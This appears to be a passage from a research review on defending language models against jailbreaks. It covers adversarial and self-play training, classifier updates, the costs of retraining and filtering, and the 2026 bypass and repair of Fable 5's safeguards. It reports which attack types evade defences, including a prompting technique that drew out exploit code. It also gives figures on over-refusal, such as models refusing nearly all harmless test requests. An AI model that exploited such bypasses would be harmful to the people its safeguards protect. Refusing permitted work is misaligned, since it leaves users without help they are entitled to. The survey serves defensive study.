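*HarmBench* (2024), which introduced the test set of that name, describes training against gradient-based search. Running the search from scratch for every example would take far too long, so the method keeps a pool of 180 attacks and improves a few of them at each training step. Every 50 steps, it replaces a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The loss has one term that makes the harmful answer less likely, one that makes a fixed refusal more likely, and an ordinary SFT term to keep the model useful.

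Gradient-based search then succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% on Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model. The trained model also resisted every other attack better than a similar model without this training, but the gains were smaller against attacks unlike the one in training, including two kinds of iterative rewriting. Similarly, when Ge and colleagues used gradient-based attacks as MART's training data, safety on ordinary prompts improved only modestly. Training a model to resist strange strings of tokens evidently does little to protect it against persuasive language.

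The HarmBench model scored 6.0 out of 10 on a test of conversation and general knowledge, compared with 6.5 for a standard chat version of the same base model. This is a noticeable loss, although the two models also differed in their other training.

### Training attacker and defender together

In MART, the attacker and the target adapt to each other only between rounds, whereas online self-play updates both throughout training. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-RedTeam, a method in which a single model plays both roles. As attacker, the model rewrites harmful requests to look innocent and harmless requests to look suspicious, and it then answers them as defender. A safety classifier determines the winner. The attacker scores by drawing out either a harmful answer or a needless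 refusal, so the game also penalises over-refusal.

Liu and colleagues prove that the defender would answer every prompt safely if the game reached a Nash equilibrium, a point where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. A plain refusal scores zero, so the defender never has to score lower. If some prompt still led to a score below zero, the attacker would gain by switching to it, and the game wouldn't be at equilibrium. "Safe" here means any answer the reward model scores at zero or above, so the theorem doesn't cover jailbreaks that fool the reward model. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that real training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium.

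The experiments compare self-play to reinforcement learning against a fixed set of attacks. All versions in the table start from Qwen2.5-14B, a chat model that already had safety training. "Chat examples" means the team mixed in SFT on ordinary conversations. DAN is a collection of handwritten jailbreaks from the internet. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of GPT-4o.

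| Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, DAN | Harmless XSTest requests answered | Preferred to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 74.2% | 21.7% | 95.6% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 12.2% | 96.8% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.0% | 97.1% | 21.0% |
| Fixed attacks and chat examples | 50.5% | 10.4% | 96.9% | 35.5% |
| Self-play and chat examples | 37.2% | 10.6% | 96.3% | 38.1% |

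Training with self-play alone protected the model much better than training on fixed attacks, but both made it worse at conversation. Adding chat examples restored that ability but removed some of the protection. In the version that Liu and colleagues recommend, self-play kept a clear advantage on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the training requests, but lost it on DAN.

The team also tested Qwen models of three sizes against three automated attacks that the training hadn't included. Iterative rewriting succeeded 39% to 51% less often after self-play. The success rate of an attack that plans a conversation over several turns fell much less, from 88% to 62% on the smallest model, 88% to 80% on the middle one and 76% to 66% on the largest. Self-play had covered only single messages, which is an important gap.

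Liu and colleagues also tested latent adversarial training (LAT), one of the defences that Li and colleagues' human red teamers attacked. LAT almost eliminated harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B, but the share of harmless XSTest requests the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to Self-RedTeam's use of one model as both attacker and defender, because they consider a model that can write good attacks unsafe. Their method, AdvGame, trains two separate models. They also argue that an attacker whose reward is the defender's loss can win by provoking gibberish, so AdvGame's attacker instead tries to make the defender treat a harmful request as harmless, or the reverse. A judge compares pairs of answers, and both models learn from these comparisons through a form of DPO.

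Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, used reinforcement learning to train both the attacker and the defender. Their method, AdvGRPO, generates several attempts at the same task and favours those that score above the group's average. They first trained the attacker alone, because a defender facing a weak attacker wins too easily to learn much. The table compares the three methods on Qwen2.5-7B, with attack success rates in the first four columns of figures.

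| Method | WildGuardTest | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.7% | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 22.0% | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 1.2% | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 2.0% | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 1.7% | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 93.6% |

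AdvGame gave the best protection but refused almost 19% of XSTest's harmless requests, compared with 4% for the original model. AdvGRPO with the larger attacker did well on XSTest but refused 11% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, up from under 1%. All the models scored within two points of the original on a test of general knowledge, but Self-RedTeam lost about ten points on a reasoning test.

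The table's figures for Self-RedTeam come from Paulus and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method. Liu and colleagues report much better results on the same base model, which had a 22.2% attack success rate on DAN and answered 96.0% of harmless XSTest requests. The two teams may have tested different versions, so the table is a poor basis for ranking Self-RedTeam.

With the larger attacker, AdvGRPO cut attack success by 93% on WildGuardTest but only 39% on DAN. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest the protection was uneven because their attacker settled on a few ways of framing a request, so the defender saw little variety. Two techniques for varying the attacker's word choices didn't fix the problem, since an attacker can keep rewording the same trick.

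Liu and colleagues found that self-play made attacks more varied. An attacker facing a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while under self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%. Even so, the self-play attacker's mix of tactics was only as varied as using fewer than five tactics equally often, out of 35 in the classification. The defender therefore trained against a narrow range of attacks, though it is meant to handle any that people invent.

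### Updating a filter from a few examples

Developers can also respond to new attacks without retraining the language model. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a system could adapt when given one successful example of each of six attack strategies. A language model turned each example into up to 1,000 similar attacks on other harmful requests. The team then tried five ways of using these attacks to adapt the system.

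All five methods leave the language model that answers users unchanged. The most successful method fine-tunes a safety classifier that reads each request before the model does. Another trains a simpler classifier on numerical summaries of the requests. The others show the existing classifier similar examples, create text-matching rules, or add a protective instruction to the user's message.

Fine-tuning the classifier cut attack success by an average of 99.6% on the same strategies and 93.6% on unfamiliar variants. The variants therefore kept about 6% of their original success, 16 times the share that the same strategies kept. Text-matching rules also worked well on the same strategies, but they lost much more of their effect on the variants than the classifier did. Attacks on the system with the fine-tuned classifier succeeded about 12% of the time across both test sets without the generated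 attacks, and about 1.3% with them.

The unfamiliar variants in this study were modified forms of attacks the classifier had already seen, such as requests encoded in a different way. The 93.6% figure is therefore good evidence that a filter can block adaptations of a known jailbreak, but weak evidence that it can block a strategy outside the six tested. Peng and colleagues also warn that attackers who learn how the system adapts might design attacks to evade it.

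The updated classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. The team had adjusted it to keep refusals steady. The harmless requests in training and testing also came from the same collection of chats, which the team acknowledges probably helped. Ordinary chats contain few requests that look dangerous, so this was an easy test of over-refusal.

### Whether continuing training generalises

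Liu and colleagues argue that a defender facing a constantly changing attacker learns general defences instead of memorising particular attacks. The most direct test of that idea is *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which retrained a safety classifier, used as a filter, while an automated attacker expanded its collection of strategies from 50 to 200. The attacker took new strategies from public sources, combined and altered old ones, and kept those that worked in trials. The team used entire families of attack only for testing.

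Attacks from those families got past the classifier 54% of the time when the collection held 50 strategies and 26% when it held 200. More training with only the original 50 lowered the rate to 49%, so most of the improvement came from the new strategies. On nine public test sets, the classifier that kept adapting caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts, compared with 89.6% for a version trained on a fixed set of attacks from the finished 200-strategy attacker.

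These results support broad, continuing training, but unfamiliar attacks still succeeded about a quarter of the time. Protection also became outdated quickly. The attacker with 150 strategies succeeded 84% of the time against the classifier from the 50-strategy stage.

Over-refusal depended heavily on the harmless part of the training data. The finished classifier allowed 80.0% of the harmless requests in the team's hardest test. It allowed 59.0% when the researchers stopped disguising harmless training requests in the same ways as harmful ones, and 25.0% when they trained it without any harmless requests. Both changes made the classifier catch more harmful prompts, so a team that measured only attack success would have counted them as improvements.

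The evidence for language models themselves is less encouraging. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (2025) pairs an attacker, which starts with strategies from published jailbreak research and learns from its failures, with a defender that starts as a circuit-breaker model, the kind that Nasr and colleagues broke on every request. *MAGIC* (2026) presents a related method that uses reinforcement learning to train a small attacking model and a defender alternately. Qi, Wu and colleagues tested the released defenders from both projects with their own attacker, which succeeded more than 92% of the time against each one.

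That attacker is unusually strong. It chooses each new strategy based on how the last one failed, and on HarmBench it succeeded on 93.7% of requests against GPT-5.5 and 78.2% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its success rate above 92% against these defenders shows that training with an evolving attacker didn't prepare them for a different one. Researchers would need to compare the number of attempts it took before and after the training to learn whether the training at least slowed it down.

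## What retraining and repair cost

Each time developers retrain a model against new attacks, they spend money on labels, computing, testing and staff time. Retraining also leaves users with more refused requests and a less capable model. OpenAI, Meta, the Allen Institute for AI and Anthropic have each reported some of these expenses and effects, but their papers don't give a total cost for one round of safety retraining. Any single price for a "retraining cycle" is therefore an estimate, and how useful it is depends on what went into it.

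### Labels

Meta has published the fullest count of human labels. For *Llama 2* (2023), Touvron and colleagues collected 1,418,091 comparisons between pairs of answers, covering both helpfulness and safety, and 27,540 example answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The comparisons took some work because annotators wrote the prompts themselves and the conversations averaged 3.9 turns. Meta collected the labels in weekly batches and trained five successive RLHF versions, an average of about 284,000 comparisons per version if spread evenly.

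Developers have to keep buying these labels as they retrain a model. Each retrained model writes somewhat different answers, which the old reward model may score inaccurately, so Touvron and colleagues considered it important to collect new comparisons of the latest version's answers before each round of training.

In only 18% of Meta's safety comparisons, the preferred answer was safe and the other was unsafe. Both answers were safe in 47% and both were unsafe in 35%. Meta therefore had to pay for between five and six comparisons, on average, to get one of the first kind, although the rest still helped to rank answers.

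The Llama 2 paper gives no price per label, but Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming study provides enough information for a rough estimate. The study paid Mechanical Turk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, so a comparison cost between 38 cents, if the conversation included four, and $1.90, if it included only one. At that rate, all 38,961 attacks would have cost $58,000 to $74,000. These figures cover crowdworkers' wages in 2022, without platform fees or quality control, and a chemist who can tell whether a dangerous answer is correct would charge far more. Developers also save money in ways that lower quality. Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons, which hides disagreement between contractors.

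### Computing

The best-known computing figures date from 2022 and make RLHF look very cheap. Ouyang and colleagues measured computing in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a quadrillion operations per second for a whole day. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, SFT took 4.9 and RLHF took 60, so SFT and RLHF together added 1.8%. Assuming Nvidia H100 chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations per second, the RLHF run would take about 3,600 chip-hours and cost $7,200 at $2 an hour.

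Post-training has become a larger share of the work. *Olmo 3* (December 2025) gives a timetable for the Allen Institute's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which took about 56 days to train on 1,024 H100s. Pretraining and its extensions took about 47 days, and SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning took about nine. At $2 per chip-hour, the whole project cost $2.75 million. The nine days of post-training, which included repeated runs with different settings, used at most 221,000 chip-hours, or $442,000.

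Nine days is 19% of the 47 days, about ten times InstructGPT's share. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because InstructGPT's is based on operations in single runs, while the 19% is based on days and includes experiments. Most of the nine days went on teaching the model to reason, write code and follow instructions, so safety training accounts for only part of the $442,000.

Even that timetable leaves out most of the experiments. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) counts about 1.49 million GPU hours for the final training runs of all the Olmo 3 models and 6.85 million for development, or 4.6 hours of development for each hour of final training. The development hours cover every stage, including pretraining, so the ratio for a round of safety training could be quite different. But a developer who reports only the final run may be leaving out most of the compute.

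Old cost figures can be too high or too low for training today. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a guide to these methods, observes that reproducing an older model gets easier and takes less data as the recipe ages. Repeating InstructGPT's training would therefore be cheaper today, though few developers would want the resulting model. The guide also describes a general trend towards more training steps, more methods and more varied data.

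### An estimate for one round

A simple formula puts the pieces together:

$$\text{cost}=L\,p+G\,g+H\,h$$

Here $L$ is the number of new comparisons and $p$ the price of each, $G$ is the number of chip-hours and $g$ the price of each, and $H$ is the number of hours people spend attacking the retrained model and $h$ their hourly rate. The table assumes $p=\$1$, $g=\$2$ and $h=\$100$.

| | Small round | Large round |
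|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | 40,000 ($40,000) | 280,000 ($280,000) |
| Chip-hours | 3,600 ($7,200) | 220,000 ($440,000) |
| Hours of testing | 1,700 ($170,000) | 1,700 ($170,000) |
| Total | $217,200 | $890,000 |
| Total with AI labels at 1 cent each | $177,600 | $612,800 |

The quantities come from real projects. The small round combines roughly the number of attacks in Anthropic's 2022 collection with InstructGPT's RLHF run. The large one combines a fifth of Llama 2's comparisons with the upper limit for Olmo 3's nine days. The testing time is close to the 1,736 hours that Anthropic's testers spent on the final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026). The price of $2 per chip-hour comes from *Olmo 3*, and the other prices are assumptions.

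Testing makes up 78% of the cost of the small round and computing makes up 49% of the large one, but both shares depend heavily on the prices assumed for testing and labels. For an earlier test of its filters, Anthropic paid $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours, or about $20 an hour, because it paid by results and most attempts failed. At that rate, testing costs $34,000, and labels become the biggest expense in the small round. In the large round, labels cost more than computing if they are over $1.57 each, and they make up 70% of the total at $5 each.

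AI feedback removes nearly all of the label cost, but in this example it cuts the total cost by only 18% in the small round and 31% in the large one. If human labels cost $5, it would cut the total cost of the large round by about 70%. The assumed price of 1 cent leaves out the work of writing the rules and checking the AI's judgments, and generating training data by machine can take a lot of computing. The Olmo 3 project used about 4.9 million hours on AMD chips to generate synthetic data, though this was for the whole project and not for safety labels.

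The formula leaves out salaries, which could exceed all the costs it includes. Ten engineers at $400,000 a year each would cost about $333,000 a month, more than the entire small round. Leading developers also train much larger models than Olmo 3, so their computing costs should be higher.

Each new version needs its own testing. Anthropic's testers sent about 1.7 million queries to four successive versions of its filter, and they couldn't use one version's results to judge the next. Automated attacks make testing cheaper, but people broke several defences that had looked strong against them.

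### Lost ability and refused requests

Comparing methods by dollar cost alone favours bad ones, since training a model to refuse everything costs very little. A comparison should also count the abilities a model loses in training, which Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". Mixing ordinary pretraining text into InstructGPT's RLHF reduced every one of these losses on public benchmarks and put the model ahead of GPT-3 on one test, but the model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two tests of reading comprehension.

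Strengthening the penalty for drifting from the starting model worked less well. It greatly reduced the model's reward and didn't fully restore its reading comprehension. InstructGPT's developers could therefore avoid most of the performance loss, but only by adding data and computation to the training run.

The side effects of safety retraining have varied widely by method. DeRTa barely reduced usefulness in its developers' tests, while latent adversarial training left Llama 3.1 8B refusing nearly all of XSTest's harmless requests. Those requests are written to look dangerous, so ordinary users would see a much smaller increase in refusals, but the model would be useless to a pharmacist or a security engineer.

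### What Anthropic's filters cost

Putting a filter around the model avoids the loss of ability that retraining can cause, but the filter has to run on every request.

Anthropic's method starts with written rules about which content to allow and which to block. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025), a model without safety training generates requests and answers that fit the rules. Software then translates, rewords and disguises these examples, and an automated attacker adds more. The researchers train the filters on all these examples and a large pool of harmless text. To cover a new threat, they edit the rules and run the process again, without needing people to label every example. The output filter scores the answer after each token and can stop it before it is finished.

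The first version of the filters was very robust. Of the 405 people Anthropic invited to attack it, about 183 took an active part, and none found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten test questions. But the filters were impractical because they refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service.

For the next version, the researchers used a smaller model and wrote many more rules about harmless content. Compared with the model alone, this version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the service by 23.7%. The refusal figure is imprecise because it represents a difference of about 19 conversations out of 5,000. It also applies to a filter that covered only chemical weapons. With broader rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic.

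The same paper compares filters with safety training. On a random sample of the testers' prompts, a model with no safety training gave harmful answers 16% of the time. Harmlessness training reduced this to 14%, adding an input filter reduced it to 2%, and adding an output filter as well reduced it to 0.5%. A separate set included only jailbreaks that worked on a model without safety training. Of these, 86% still worked after harmlessness training, and fewer than 5% got past the filters.

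These results don't show that RLHF stops only about one jailbreak in seven. In the first test, people had written the prompts to beat filters, and many had reworded the questions until they were nearly harmless. The second set consisted of attacks, some designed specifically to get past filters. The paper also doesn't separate the effect of RLHF from that of the rest of Claude's harmlessness training. OpenAI's 82% figure for GPT-4 isn't counterevidence, because it doesn't measure jailbreaks.

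*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a large fall in running costs over four versions:

| Version | Computing, relative to the older system's filters | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 queries | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output filters | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads request and answer together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter first, better filter if needed | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
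| Probe first, better filter if needed | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving comes from running the expensive filter on only a few requests. If the first stage costs $c_1$ per request, the second costs $c_2$, and a share $q$ of requests goes on to the second, the average cost is

$$c_1+q\,c_2$$

In the third version, the first filter uses about a third as much compute as the second and passes about 10% of traffic on to it. Setting $c_2=1$ gives an average compute of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The last version replaces the first filter with a probe, a small calculation on the internal activity that the language model already produces. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, so the average falls to about 0.055. This is a nearly eightfold reduction, which matches the paper's figure.

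If the older filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the service, 3.5% of that increase is about 0.8% of the original cost. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the newer filters' overhead at roughly 1%. A company that spends $100 million a year on running its models would pay about $24 million a year for the older filters and $1 million for the newer ones. That $1 million is only slightly more than the estimate above for one large round of retraining.

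The improvement in refusals is harder to judge. Anthropic's summary describes the new rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38% in 2025. In the table, the older system's rate is 0.073%, so the drop is only 32%, and the two middle versions refused less than the final one. The table's comparison is more trustworthy because the 0.38% came from a different sample, with different rules and thresholds.

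The evidence for better robustness is also weaker than the evidence for lower cost. Testers found one serious weakness in the final version in 198,000 queries. If it were no more robust than the oldest version, they would have found 3.7 on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The difference between the final version and the one just before it could easily be due to chance. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for that previous version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

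If a service receives a million harmless requests a day and each needless refusal costs it 10 cents in lost goodwill or business, refusing 44% of them would cost $16 million a year. Refusing 0.38% would cost $139,000, and 0.05% about $18,000. The 10 cents is a guess, and the refusals would not be spread evenly among users. The 2025 filters' extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions, so chemists and chemistry students would receive many of them.

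### The withdrawal and repair of Fable 5

The best-documented repair of a commercial model happened in the summer of 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, offered to selected partners. On June 12 the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern, and the company shut off both models for everyone because it couldn't check its users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access to Fable 5 returned on July 1.

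The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a minor bypass. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit.

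Anthropic's argument also depends on its filters deliberately blocking many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak can therefore get past the filter without reaching anything dangerous, and Anthropic says the Amazon technique is one such jailbreak.

That is a reasonable account of how much harm the bypass could do, but the safeguard still failed. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* points out that the filters were supposed to block that type of use. Anthropic also had an interest in calling the problem small. It reports that government researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and considered both extremely strong. That supports Anthropic's view, but the government has not published most of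 its reasons for the order.

Anthropic's retrained classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic hasn't said how many more. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a programmer whose work triggers the classifier gets a weaker answer instead of none.

The 99% applies to a technique the developer had already studied, and the *Rapid Response* experiments suggest that variants would get through more often.

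The 18 days between the order and its removal are a poor measure of how long Anthropic took to train and test the classifier, because in that time the company also reviewed the report with Amazon and the government and settled the terms of the release. According to the Center for AI Safety, the Commerce Secretary's letter recorded the company's agreement to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

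Most of the expense probably came from things other than retraining. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and for nearly three weeks none of them could use it. In the month before launch, the company had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards. Testers inside and outside the company had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, a policy that it says carries real costs with customers. It has not given a dollar figure for any of this.

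### Biology filters and the November release pause

Repairs can also loosen safeguards that block too much. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, because Anthropic judged that the model could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. The company chose this over delaying the launch for weeks or months to build a more precise filter. As a result, users' ordinary questions about symptoms or lab results went to a weaker model.

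Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) describes the correction, which took "several weeks". Staff rewrote the classifier's rules to specify in detail which harmless uses to allow, asked experts to comment, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught dangerous requests. In the company's tests, biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so professional biologists gained much less than patients and students.

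The closest thing to a published repair time for this model is "several weeks", which includes expert review as well as training. Anthropic didn't report how well the narrower filter resists jailbreaks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in biology in its July test, but that test covered only the earlier, broader filter.

By November, Anthropic had "paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which weren't yet good enough for more capable models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists the pause among the company's steps to slow down in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), quoted in Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. He describes the delays as costly but gives no amount, and the quoted passage sets no end date.

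In the opening paragraphs, Johnson merges this pause with a separate decision to delay pretraining the next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the delay is meant to improve security and alignment and that no particular incident prompted it. Only the release pause resulted directly from inadequate protection against misuse.

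The training delay does give an idea of what staff time can cost. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects that include alignment. At an assumed $400,000 a year each, six weeks of their time costs about $4.6 million, five times the large retraining round in the estimate. Much of their work has nothing to do with jailbreaks, so this figure can't be treated as the cost of one repair.
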